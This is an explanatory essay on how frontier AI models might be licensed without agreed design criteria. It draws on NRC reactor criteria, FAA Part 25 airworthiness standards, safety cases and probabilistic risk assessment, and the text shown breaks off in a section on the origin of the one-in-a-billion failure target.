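# Licensing frontier AI models without agreed design criteria: what nuclear and aviation certification show

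## What a design code does, and what a license would rest on without one

Governments require a license to operate certain dangerous technologies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new type of airliner may enter service. Both agencies check each application against a design code, which consists of agreed design criteria and the standards and guidance that show how to meet them. A design criterion is a written requirement that a design must meet before the regulator approves it. The best-known sets of criteria are the General Design Criteria for reactors and the Part 25 airworthiness standards for large airplanes.

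Frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, have no design code, and no country has yet licensed such a model the way the NRC licenses a reactor. If a country decided to, a developer applying to release a new model might submit test results, a description of the safeguards and a statement that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The responsible official would then have to approve or reject the application with no agreed criteria to compare it with, and reading the file more closely would not supply them.

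### Rules, results and arguments

Regulators have three broad ways of telling an applicant what to show. The first, a prescriptive rule, specifies what the design must contain or how the applicant must build it. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a clifftop where the owner must install a rail one meter high. An inspector can check the rail's height with a tape measure.

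A performance-based rule sets the required result and leaves the design to the applicant. In the NRC's skydiving example, a law might require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device should open it. Inspection is harder under such a rule, but the inspector can still measure the altitude.

A safety case is the applicant's own step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, for why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The reviewer's task is to find weak steps in that argument. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) uses fire in an airliner's cargo hold to show how safety analysis proceeds. In a safety case for this hazard, the applicant might claim that such a fire will not endanger the aircraft, argue that an automatic system will detect and suppress it, and offer test results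 as evidence. The argument must also cover the detection and suppression system, which can fail and can create hazards of its own.

The boundary between these approaches is less clear than the examples suggest. A speaker at the Software Certification Consortium (2025), who was not speaking for the NRC, warned that people in the nuclear field use "performance-based" in several senses. For AI, it matters a good deal whether a goal comes with a measurement. The clifftop goal that Penny and colleagues give alongside their rail example, "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff", does not. A rule that a released model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon would also name an outcome without a way to measure it. Until there was an agreed test, the regulator would still have to weigh the applicant's argument.

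Existing regimes combine these approaches. US airworthiness rules set a result that aircraft systems must meet. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". For the software inside those systems, the FAA accepted DO-178B, an industry guideline that, as Rushby describes it, contains 66 objectives for plans, reviews, tests and documents and requires all of them for the most critical software. British rules for air traffic control software instead set safety goals and called for arguments and evidence from the service provider, yet Penny and colleagues still expected compliance with a standard such as DO-178B to be part of that evidence. When the NRC began moving toward rules based on risk and performance, an NRC white paper noted that the existing requirements would have to stay in force while the new ones were being developed.

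The licensing basis, called the certification basis in aviation, is the full set of requirements against which the regulator judges a particular application. According to Rushby, the FAA establishes it in consultation with the manufacturer, from the applicable regulations and any special conditions for that aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, a method such as a test, analysis or industry standard that the regulator accepts as showing that the design meets a requirement. The manufacturer must meet the requirements but usually has some choice of means. FAA guidance described DO-178B as "a means, but not the only means" of securing approval. Nuclear practice is similar. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), the manual its staff use to review applications, is not mandatory, but an applicant who departs from its criteria has to identify the differences and evaluate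 how the alternative complies with the regulations.

In these terms, a developer's test results are a possible means of compliance with requirements that nobody has written, so the official has no licensing basis.

### What a code gives the regulator

*Implementation of Standard Review Plans* (Schroeder, 1974) gives a good account of what written criteria do for the people who apply them. Schroeder, a senior licensing official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was explaining to industry the criteria his staff had been writing.

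The staff had been producing a finite list of questions. The agency divided about 220 review plans among fifteen specialist branches, with each plan matched to a subsection of the safety analysis report that every applicant submits. A plan describes what the reviewer examines, the acceptance criteria, the procedure and the kind of conclusion to reach. An applicant can dispute whether a question belongs on the list, but both sides know what is on it. Drafting the list also showed the staff where criteria were missing, and they referred those gaps to the office that wrote standards.

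The plans also set a stopping point for each review. Any answer about a complicated machine can prompt another question, and without written criteria a reviewer has no principled place to stop. The plans specified the expected depth of review and the bases for acceptability, and they aimed for "reasonable verification" that a design met the criteria, which is much less than certainty. In some areas reviewers only had to confirm that the applicant had specified the appropriate codes, while in others they might run their own calculations. They could skip a new review of any feature that closely resembled one on an earlier plant.

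Equal treatment was urgent in 1974 because the number of professionals doing safety reviews had grown from about 70 to about 220 in two years, and many of the newcomers knew little about how the agency had decided earlier cases. Schroeder wanted them to take the same position when the same problem came up. He also knew that applicants worried about "ratchets", the industry's word for requirements that creep upward. A committee of senior managers reviewed proposals to tighten or loosen requirements, and could compare them with the current practice recorded in the plans. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996) still gave the quality and uniformity of staff reviews as its principal purpose.

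Finally, a code records lessons from past accidents. The 1981 revision of the plan added requirements that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a later program set out to add the operating experience gathered since. Aviation does the same with its accident investigations. Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He credited this partly to learning from accidents, but also to the small number of experienced manufacturers, their safety culture and the industry's conservatism. It is hard to say how much the written standard would achieve without these other factors.

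A design code is also limited in the mistakes it can catch, and it works best when somebody has already worked out what can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft accidents have come from failures to check a system against its specification and safety requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, they write, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

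Schroeder said in his speech that he had told his authors to write down what they were already doing and not to break new ground. So at least for this layer of the nuclear code, regulators decided individual applications before the review criteria were written down. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to license AI models case by case without a code, provided the cases are similar enough for a pattern to emerge.

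### What it costs

The features that make a code useful also make it hard to apply to new designs. The review plans covered water-cooled reactors, and staff had to adapt them for other types. Applicants could propose unfamiliar solutions, but the NRC warned of longer reviews and more extensive questioning. Bull, writing about aviation, argues more strongly that prescriptive rules capture past lessons effectively but that innovative designs often cannot comply with them.

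Codes also become outdated. An established practice may be the best available when a committee writes it into a rule and a poor one ten years later. Penny and colleagues thought it quite probable that prescriptive rules would eventually stop companies from adopting current best practice. Aviation has coped because, in Rushby's account, passenger aircraft are fundamentally alike and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. The software guideline could keep pace with the aircraft through editions in 1982, 1985, 1992 and 2012, but methods of writing and checking software changed faster than the guideline did.

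Standards also rarely record the reasons for their requirements. Rushby suggests thinking of a standard as a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, whose argument the committee worked out but did not write down. His example is a demanding software test that DO-178B requires for the most critical code. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that should never run. An applicant may offer an alternative that satisfies the "intent" of the objective, but one that covers only the obvious purpose could weaken the standard without anyone noticing.

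Mandating specific actions can also reduce safety work to form-filling. Penny and colleagues argue that if a company only has to carry out those actions, an accident looks like the fault of whoever wrote the rules, and the regulator becomes responsible for safety in practice even though the law still places that responsibility on the company. They wanted to move away from a "tick-box mentality" and from documenting how hard people had tried. Rushby adds that a generic standard can be excessive in one area and too lax in another, and that the lax part may go unnoticed because the only test is whether the evidence satisfies the standard.

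Still, the safety case is not an obvious replacement for a design code. It can fit one system precisely, and it sets out its reasoning for others to challenge, but it doesn't get the collective scrutiny that goes into a standard. Rushby cites the independent review into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Penny and colleagues reported that some defense contractors still had difficulty producing reasonable arguments or convincing evidence after several years of goal-based standards. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. The argument for them rests mostly on reasoning about how they ought to help, which is weak support for relying on them alone.

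### Why AI has no code, and where the licensing debate began

A design code for frontier models would need knowledge that engineers do not yet have. A model's behavior emerges from training on data, and no one specifies it line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers therefore lack strong knowledge of how the system operates in a given instance, which makes it difficult to specify how it works and to verify it against that specification. There is also no settled catalog of failure mechanisms like the one that decades of accident reports gave aviation. Designs change quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and by December Google's DeepMind had developed Gopher, which did better on a wide range of tests. Finally, the FAA approves software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine, because hazards depend on the setting, but a general-purpose model is used in settings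 its developer cannot list in advance.

People who object to borrowing from nuclear regulation usually point to differences like these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most are about weapons, strategy and treaties, but some cover domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That seems right for design codes. A regulator needs the four functions above whatever the technology, so we can check how many of them any substitute would supply.

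The present debate about licensing largely starts with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that frontier models pose three problems for a regulator: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent harmful use after release, and capabilities spread quickly through copying, theft or open publication. It proposes a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement might include a license to deploy a model widely, and possibly another to develop one, because a model can be stolen before its release and companies use models internally long before the public does.

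The deployment license the paper describes would go to a developer who demonstrates compliance with a specified set of safety standards. It therefore depends on standards that were missing, as the paper acknowledges. The paper calls standards for such models "nascent", says that the field lacks a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods, and warns that premature rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and then be hard to change. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and suggests that the burden could be excessive for the models of 2023.

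Anderljung and colleagues proposed initial standards that included risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules tied to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. These are mainly duties on the developer to examine a model and act on the findings. They don't specify what properties the model must have to pass, so they resemble the review procedures for reactors and airliners more than the design criteria. Governments have since passed laws on AI, but there are still no binding design criteria for frontier models.

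A regulator who had to license a frontier AI model without agreed design criteria would do well to start with how nuclear and aviation regulators use their codes to decide applications, and what they did when no rule fitted a design. The regulator would then have to choose a yardstick, work out whether anyone can draft criteria that would hold for more than one generation of models, and set the acceptance limit, the level of risk or other measure that the applicant must show the model does not exceed. The developer would then have to build a safety case, and someone would have to review it with no code to check it against. How far the safety case can substitute for a code depends on how those steps go.

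## How the General Design Criteria decide a reactor application

The General Design Criteria are 55 written requirements that the NRC uses to judge the design of a nuclear power plant. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted them in February 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Most are one paragraph long.

In a water-cooled reactor, uranium fuel pellets sit inside long, thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries off the heat. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat long afterward, and without cooling that heat can destroy the cladding and melt the fuel. Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the cladding, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building around them. Most of the criteria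 are about keeping those barriers intact or keeping the fuel cool.

The current text, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. Overall requirements | 1–5 | Quality standards and records, natural hazards, fire, equipment that reactors share |
| II. Protection by multiple fission product barriers | 10–19 | Core, coolant system, containment, instruments, electric power, control room |
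| III. Protection and reactivity control systems | 20–29 | Systems that detect trouble and control or stop the chain reaction |
| IV. Fluid systems | 30–46 | Coolant piping, emergency cooling, containment cooling, and their inspection and testing |
| V. Reactor containment | 50–57 | Strength, leak testing, valves on pipes that pass through the wall |
| VI. Fuel and radioactivity control | 60–64 | Releases, fuel storage, radiation monitoring |

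The numbering has gaps because an earlier draft had 70 criteria. The drafters merged or deleted some and tried to keep the old numbers, according to *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B* (2002), which J.N. Sorensen wrote for the NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

### The applicant writes its own list

An applicant for a construction permit must submit "principal design criteria" for its plant, which are the design, construction, testing and performance requirements for everything important to safety. The General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for these criteria when the plant is water-cooled and similar in design and location to plants that already have permits, and serve as guidance for other kinds of reactor.

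*General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 notice announcing the rule, described how the Commission would use the principal design criteria that an applicant proposes. Once it had accepted the criteria, it would incorporate them in the construction permit. Before granting an operating license, it would require assurance that the detailed design and construction met them and that the applicant had justified any changes. The criteria are therefore a large part of a plant's licensing basis.

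The Commission expected some plants to need criteria beyond those on its list, because of an unusual site or an advanced design, and accepted that others might not need every criterion. In such cases the applicant has to identify and justify the departures. The Commission also named four matters it had not settled, including how much redundancy a cooling system needs and how to treat several backups that fail together for a systematic reason. Applicants still had to address these matters in their designs. All four remain in the text in force in August 2026, in nearly the same words. So even this code leaves much open to argument, and an applicant cannot defend a dangerous feature by pointing out that no criterion covers it.

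The criteria aim at "reasonable assurance" that a plant can run without undue risk to the public, which Sorensen equates with the "adequate protection" standard derived from the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC presumes that a plant complying with its regulations provides adequate protection, so its reviewers don't have to decide again how safe a reactor should be each time a utility applies.

The criteria have changed little and were last amended in August 2007. That may not last, because an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In July 2026 the agency proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let applicants depart from the criteria by giving their reasons in the application, without separately requesting an exemption. The NRC says its review of those reasons would stay the same. Public comment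 closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### What the criteria require

Criterion 10 requires the core and its cooling, control and protection systems to have enough margin to keep the fuel within "specified acceptable fuel design limits" during normal operation. Normal operation includes mishaps a plant can expect at least once in its life, such as losing all power from the grid. The criterion does not set numerical limits. The applicant proposes them for its own fuel, and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

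The protection system consists of the sensors and circuits that shut the reactor down and start the emergency equipment. Criterion 22 requires the system to keep working despite the effects of natural hazards, maintenance, testing and accidents on its redundant channels. Designers also have to use diversity "to the extent practical", for example by having one channel detect a problem from pressure and another from temperature. Without diversity, a flaw shared by identical sensors could disable every channel, even if the system can tolerate one sensor breaking.

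Criterion 35 requires a system that provides "abundant" emergency core cooling. After any loss of coolant, the system must remove heat fast enough to prevent fuel damage that would interfere with further cooling, and it must keep the reaction between hot cladding and water to a negligible amount. It must work on either the plant's own power or grid power alone, even with one failure somewhere in the system.

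Criterion 16 requires the containment to provide an "essentially leak-tight" barrier, and Criterion 50 requires its structure to withstand, with margin, the calculated pressure and temperature of any loss-of-coolant accident. In setting that margin, designers must account for the limited experience and data on how accidents unfold.

Criteria 36 and 37 require designers to make the emergency cooling system easy to inspect and test. The tests include the full sequence that would bring the system into operation, under conditions as close to the design conditions as practical. Sorensen counted 13 criteria, almost a quarter of the total, about inspecting or testing equipment that other criteria require. The emphasis makes sense for equipment that may sit idle for decades, since a periodic test may be the only way to find out it has stopped working.

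In Sorensen's analysis, nearly all of the 55 criteria require a function, a margin, or some provision for inspection and testing. None prescribes a type of pump or the thickness of a wall. They are closer to performance-based rules than to prescriptive ones, but words like "abundant" and "sufficient" are no easier to measure than the goal of keeping people from falling off a cliff. Criterion 19 contains the only numerical safety limit, a cap of 5 rem on the radiation dose to people in the control room during an accident.

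A few criteria specify hardware. Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods. Criterion 55 lists four permitted arrangements of valves for certain pipes that pass through the containment wall, and it forbids a simple check valve as the automatic valve outside the wall. An applicant may still justify a different arrangement for particular kinds of pipe, such as instrument lines.

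### From "abundant" cooling to a temperature limit

A reviewer cannot check a design against the word "abundant", so more specific documents have to supply the detail.

The criteria first define a loss-of-coolant accident as a break in the reactor's pressure boundary that loses water faster than the normal supply can replace it. This includes breaks up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. A loss-of-coolant accident is a design-basis accident, a specified accident that a plant must be able to withstand within stated limits.

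The limits are in 10 CFR 50.46, which applies to reactors with uranium oxide fuel in zirconium-alloy cladding. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's original thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of what would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

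These numbers reflect the chemistry of zirconium. The hot metal reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, so an overheated core can begin to heat itself faster than water can cool it. Brittle tubes may then shatter when cold water reaches them. Laboratory tests on heated cladding gave regulators a basis for deciding what it could withstand.

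No one tests a finished plant by breaking its largest pipe, so the applicant submits a computer calculation. The calculation must cover breaks of different sizes and locations to find the worst one. Section 50.46 permits a realistic model if the applicant accounts for the uncertainties and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. Alternatively, the applicant can follow Appendix K to Part 50, which prescribes pessimistic assumptions, including 20 percent more heat from radioactive decay than a standard formula gives.

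NRC staff also publish regulatory guides, which describe methods they will accept. Under a 1989 guide, a 95 percent probability of staying within the limits is sufficient for realistic calculations of emergency cooling. Like the *Standard Review Plan*, these guides are not mandatory.

The calculation gives figures for the equipment, such as the flow a pump must deliver. These figures are part of the plant's "design bases", which the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines as the functions that equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. The values can come from accepted engineering practice or analysis of a postulated accident.

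To ensure that the pumps and pipes also hold together, the NRC relies largely on the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Codes of this kind cover materials, welds and pressure tests, and contain much of the prescriptive detail missing from the General Design Criteria. Criterion 1 requires applicants to evaluate whether such a code is adequate and to supplement it where it isn't. The NRC makes particular editions binding by adopting them in its regulations. It expects to finish approving the 2023 edition in January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

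Browns Ferry, a plant with three reactors in Alabama, provides an early example of the resulting paperwork. Its designers worked from drafts of the criteria. The owner's *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria* interprets the intent of each group of criteria, concludes that the plant conforms, and cites the relevant parts of the safety analysis report. For the reactor vessel, it cites the 1965 edition of the ASME code, and it describes a test of the coolant system with water at 1,560 pounds per square inch. For emergency cooling, it claims that the system prevents excessive cladding temperatures across the whole range of postulated breaks. The document resembles a safety case, except that the regulator chose the claims the owner had to defend.

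### Losing two cooling trains out of four

The single-failure criterion requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. By Sorensen's count, nine of the General Design Criteria, including Criterion 35, contain the phrase "assuming a single failure". The example here uses an invented plant, and all its figures are made up except the 2,200°F limit.

The plant has four cooling trains, each with its own pump, water tank and power supply. Each train feeds one of four pipes that lead to the reactor. The applicant calculates the peak cladding temperature after a large pipe break with different numbers of trains working.

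| Trains delivering water to the core | Peak cladding temperature | Within the 2,200°F limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700°F | Yes |
| 2 | 2,000°F | Yes |
| 1 | 2,500°F | No |

Suppose one of the four pipes breaks. The train connected to it still runs, but its water pours out through the break, which leaves three to cool the core. The applicant then has to assume the most damaging single failure, say a diesel generator that doesn't start, which disables a second train. The remaining two keep the cladding at 2,000°F, so the plant passes.

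If the plant had only three trains of this size, the break and the failure would leave one, and the design would fail at 2,500°F. The criterion allows the designer either to add a fourth train or to make each of the three large enough to do the job alone.

Now suppose the plant has four trains but two of them depend on the same diesel generator. Under Appendix A, several failures that result from a single occurrence count as one failure, so the applicant has to assume both trains fail. If the break disables one of the other two trains, only one is left and the design fails, though it has as many pumps as before.

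The test is easy to apply because a reviewer doesn't need to know how often diesel generators fail, but it doesn't measure how reliable the whole system is. Suppose that each of the three trains left after the break has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, independently of the others. Cooling is inadequate if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one shared fault, such as the same wrong setting on every pump, disables all three trains, the total rises to about 13 in 10,000, more than four times as high.

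This is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. A strict reader might count a repeated wrong setting as a single occurrence, but the criteria do not settle the point. Systematic failures of redundant equipment are one of four matters the Atomic Energy Commission left open in 1971.

Browns Ferry later suffered a common-cause failure. The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant statement had described the circuits of the protection systems as physically and electrically separate, so that no single event could defeat them. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems, so the operators had to use other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

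### What the criteria take for granted

All of this depends on knowledge that engineers had before anyone applied for a license. The temperature limit makes sense only because they understand how zirconium behaves in steam. Where knowledge is limited, the criteria call for margin. Criterion 2, for example, requires designers to consider the most severe natural hazards on record for the area and to add margin because the record is short.

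The method also needs a bounded list of accidents. Criterion 28 names several that could suddenly increase the power of the chain reaction, including the ejection of a control rod and a rush of cold water into the core. A reviewer can check each one and reasonably hope that a plant that survives the severe cases will survive milder ones. The single-failure criterion also requires engineers to know how a pump or valve fails, and it assumes that failures are rare and independent enough to consider one at a time. A regulator of frontier AI models would start with much less knowledge of the possible accidents and of how components fail.

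Some of the knowledge stops applying when the type of reactor changes. Industry interest in the gas-cooled pebble-bed reactor led Sorensen to review which criteria could apply to designs not cooled by ordinary water. He concluded that slightly more than half could, some with qualifications, and that the NRC should modify or replace the rest. He judged that the criteria on quality records, fire protection and independent protection channels could apply, but those on testing the emergency cooling system and removing heat from the containment could not. He marked the containment requirement itself "maybe". This was one engineer's judgment, and the report states that his views are not necessarily the committee's. Still, it is plausible that the more closely a criterion describes a water-cooled plant, the less useful it is for other designs.

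Even for water-cooled plants, the list of accidents is open to dispute. The NRC proposal would revise Criterion 28 so that applicants no longer have to analyze the ejection or dropping of a control rod. They could instead propose and justify a different design-basis accident for their own design. The agency expects this change to remove unnecessary conservatism. The applicant would help choose the test it must pass, subject to the NRC's agreement.

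### Three Mile Island and probabilistic risk assessment

The main criticism of the criteria is that serious accidents may not resemble the ones on the list. In March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as intended. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Two valves in the backup water supply were closed when they should have been open. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the instruments and believed the reactor held too much water. They cut the flow back, and about half the core melted.

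Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, but this accident was a slow leak through a valve. Several things went wrong together, whereas the single-failure criterion assumes one failure after the initial event. The emergency cooling system started and had enough capacity, but it failed to protect the core because operators turned it down, and component tests do not cover operators' mistakes. In the criteria's favor, the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. This is an example of defense in depth, the use of successive safeguards so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

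Probabilistic risk assessment was the reply to this criticism. Analysts start with an initiating event, trace how equipment and people might respond, and estimate the probability of each branch. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses its normal water supply once a year, that the relief valve sticks open in 1 of 100 such cases, and that operators then wrongly cut back the cooling in 1 of 50. This sequence would occur about once in 5,000 years at one reactor, and about once a century across 50 similar reactors. Reviewers who assumed one failure at a time would not find this risk.

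The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, had applied probabilistic risk assessment in 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island. It found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error made important contributions to risk. Critics objected to the study's numbers, and in January 1979 the NRC said that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. After the accident, the agency took the method more seriously. In 1988 it asked the operator of every working plant to look for that plant's vulnerabilities to severe accidents, and the operators relied on probabilistic risk assessment to do so. The NRC also wrote rules for particular combinations of failures, such as the loss of all alternating-current power.

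The General Design Criteria stayed in force throughout. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes probabilistic risk assessment as largely complementary under the older licensing rules and central only under Part 53, the alternative framework that the NRC completed in March 2026. There are good reasons to keep the criteria alongside risk assessment, because an analyst can estimate the probability of an accident sequence only if somebody has thought of it, and estimates of human error are much less certain than estimates of pump failure rates.

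The July 2026 proposal would go further and use probabilities to decide which accidents belong on the list. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's reasoning that the choice of events determines which equipment needs more stringent treatment and what that equipment must be able to do. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the thresholds in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). An event expected at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation would be a design-basis event, which the applicant would analyze with the traditional conservative methods. The applicant could use realistic assumptions for events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million years, and could ignore rarer events unless another regulation covered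 them.

These thresholds apply to the event that starts an accident. Three Mile Island began with a fairly ordinary loss of water supply, and the damage came from what followed, so the frequency of the initiating event would have been a poor guide to the danger. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that a method already in use for advanced reactors counts whole sequences of events, and warned that having two approaches could cause confusion. It found the overall approach viable but suggested adding limits on consequences in each category.

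The committee also questioned a passage in the draft guidance that treats compliance with Part 50 as inherently providing adequate defense in depth. It agreed that this holds for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC originally wrote the rules. It did not think this was evident for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating experience, and it suggested that applicants with such designs would need to assess defense in depth separately.

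## How Part 25 decides an airliner application

Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the airworthiness standards for large airplanes. It dates from December 1964, according to the eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*. A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, the agency's approval of the design, and must show that the airplane complies with each applicable section.

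Part 25 is much longer than the General Design Criteria for reactors, and more of its sections contain numbers. Some sections set a safety margin, some require a demonstration, and section 25.1309 limits how often a system may fail dangerously.

### Breaking a wing and emptying a cabin

Section 25.303 sets a safety factor of 1.5 for the airplane's structure. Engineers work out the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, for example in a violent gust. They multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing.

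Manufacturers often bend a full-size wing to check their calculations. The Boeing 777's wing broke at 154 percent of limit load in 1995. The Airbus A380's broke slightly below 150 percent in 2006, and Airbus had to strengthen it. Because the requirement was set at 150 percent, nobody had to debate whether the wing was strong enough in some general sense.

The factor comes from engineering experience rather than from a target accident rate. American designers were using it by the 1930s. It allows for weaker batches of metal, imperfect workmanship and loads that nobody predicted.

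For some system failures, though, the FAA now ties the margin to the probability of the failure. Many modern airliners have computers that move the control surfaces to reduce the load on the wing in a gust, so the wing may face higher loads if the computers fail. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added section 25.302 to cover such failures, effective September 26, 2024. At the moment of failure, the structure needs the full factor of 1.5 if the failure is comparatively likely, but only 1.25 if its probability is about one in a billion per hour. The FAA had applied similar criteria through special conditions for more than 20 years.

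Section 25.803 requires the manufacturer of an airplane with more than 44 passenger seats to show in a test that a full load of passengers and crew can evacuate to the ground within 90 seconds. The test takes place in darkness with no more than half the exits available, and the volunteers must include a minimum share of women and of people over 50. In the A380's 2006 test, 873 people evacuated in 78 seconds.

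The test result predicts real evacuations poorly. Volunteers know that nothing is on fire, and the cabin has no smoke. When a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 burned on a runway in Tokyo in January 2024, all 379 people on board got out, but it took more than ten minutes. The test is still useful for comparing cabin layouts and for finding a bad one before the aircraft carries passengers.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's advisory circular on section 25.1309, explains why the agency uses a timed test for evacuation instead of a probability. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define scenarios for an applicant to analyze. It therefore exempted escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirements, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for them instead. This is a sensible precedent for a regulator of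 AI models, who would often be unable to estimate how likely a misuse or an accident is, but the regulator would still have to know which features or demonstrations to require.

### Section 25.1309, step by step

Section 25.1309 covers most of the airplane's systems, including electrical power, hydraulics, cockpit displays and flight controls. It has become much more specific. An early version, in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required only that designers prevent hazards to the airplane if equipment failed. By 2019, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable" (LegalFix, *Equipment, systems, and installations*). The 2024 amendment defined that term and others in the regulations and added conditions.

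The applicant begins by listing failure conditions, the ways failures or errors could affect the airplane or the people in and around it. Engineers ask, for each function, what would happen if the airplane lost it or if it operated wrongly. They can do much of this before the design details are settled. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no such short list of failures.

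The applicant then classifies each condition by the severity of its effects, which determines how often the condition may occur.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
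| Major | Significant loss of margin or increase in workload, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew too burdened to be relied on, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

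The words in the third column are the legal requirement, and the numbers in the fourth are guidance on how to meet it. "Remote" means the failure condition may occur several times over the combined life of a number of airplanes of the type. "Extremely improbable" means nobody expects it to occur in the life of the whole fleet.

To calculate the average probability per flight hour, analysts estimate how many times the condition will occur over the lives of all airplanes of the type and divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. They usually build the estimate from component failure rates, using a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce the condition. The component data are rarely precise, so the FAA accepts results "on the order of" the stated value. For a catastrophic condition, it allows a factor of three.

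Severity also determines how much evidence the applicant needs. For a major condition, a good service record on similar airplanes may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually require a detailed analysis that combines calculation with engineering judgment, although the FAA may accept judgment alone for a simple, familiar installation. An applicant who underrates a condition's severity therefore gets a looser limit and a lighter review.

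Finally, the applicant must show that no single failure can produce a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA took this position in its 1988 guidance, and the 2024 amendment added it to section 25.1309. The agency will disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the applicant may not use a probability calculation to show this.

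Some protective equipment gets different treatment. An airliner may have only one system for detecting and putting out a fire in the cargo hold, because losing that system does no harm unless there is also a fire. Any single failure that disables the system must meet the criteria for a major condition.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure from their experience with Concorde. The FAA explains their reasoning in an appendix to its circular, and each step is a rough estimate.

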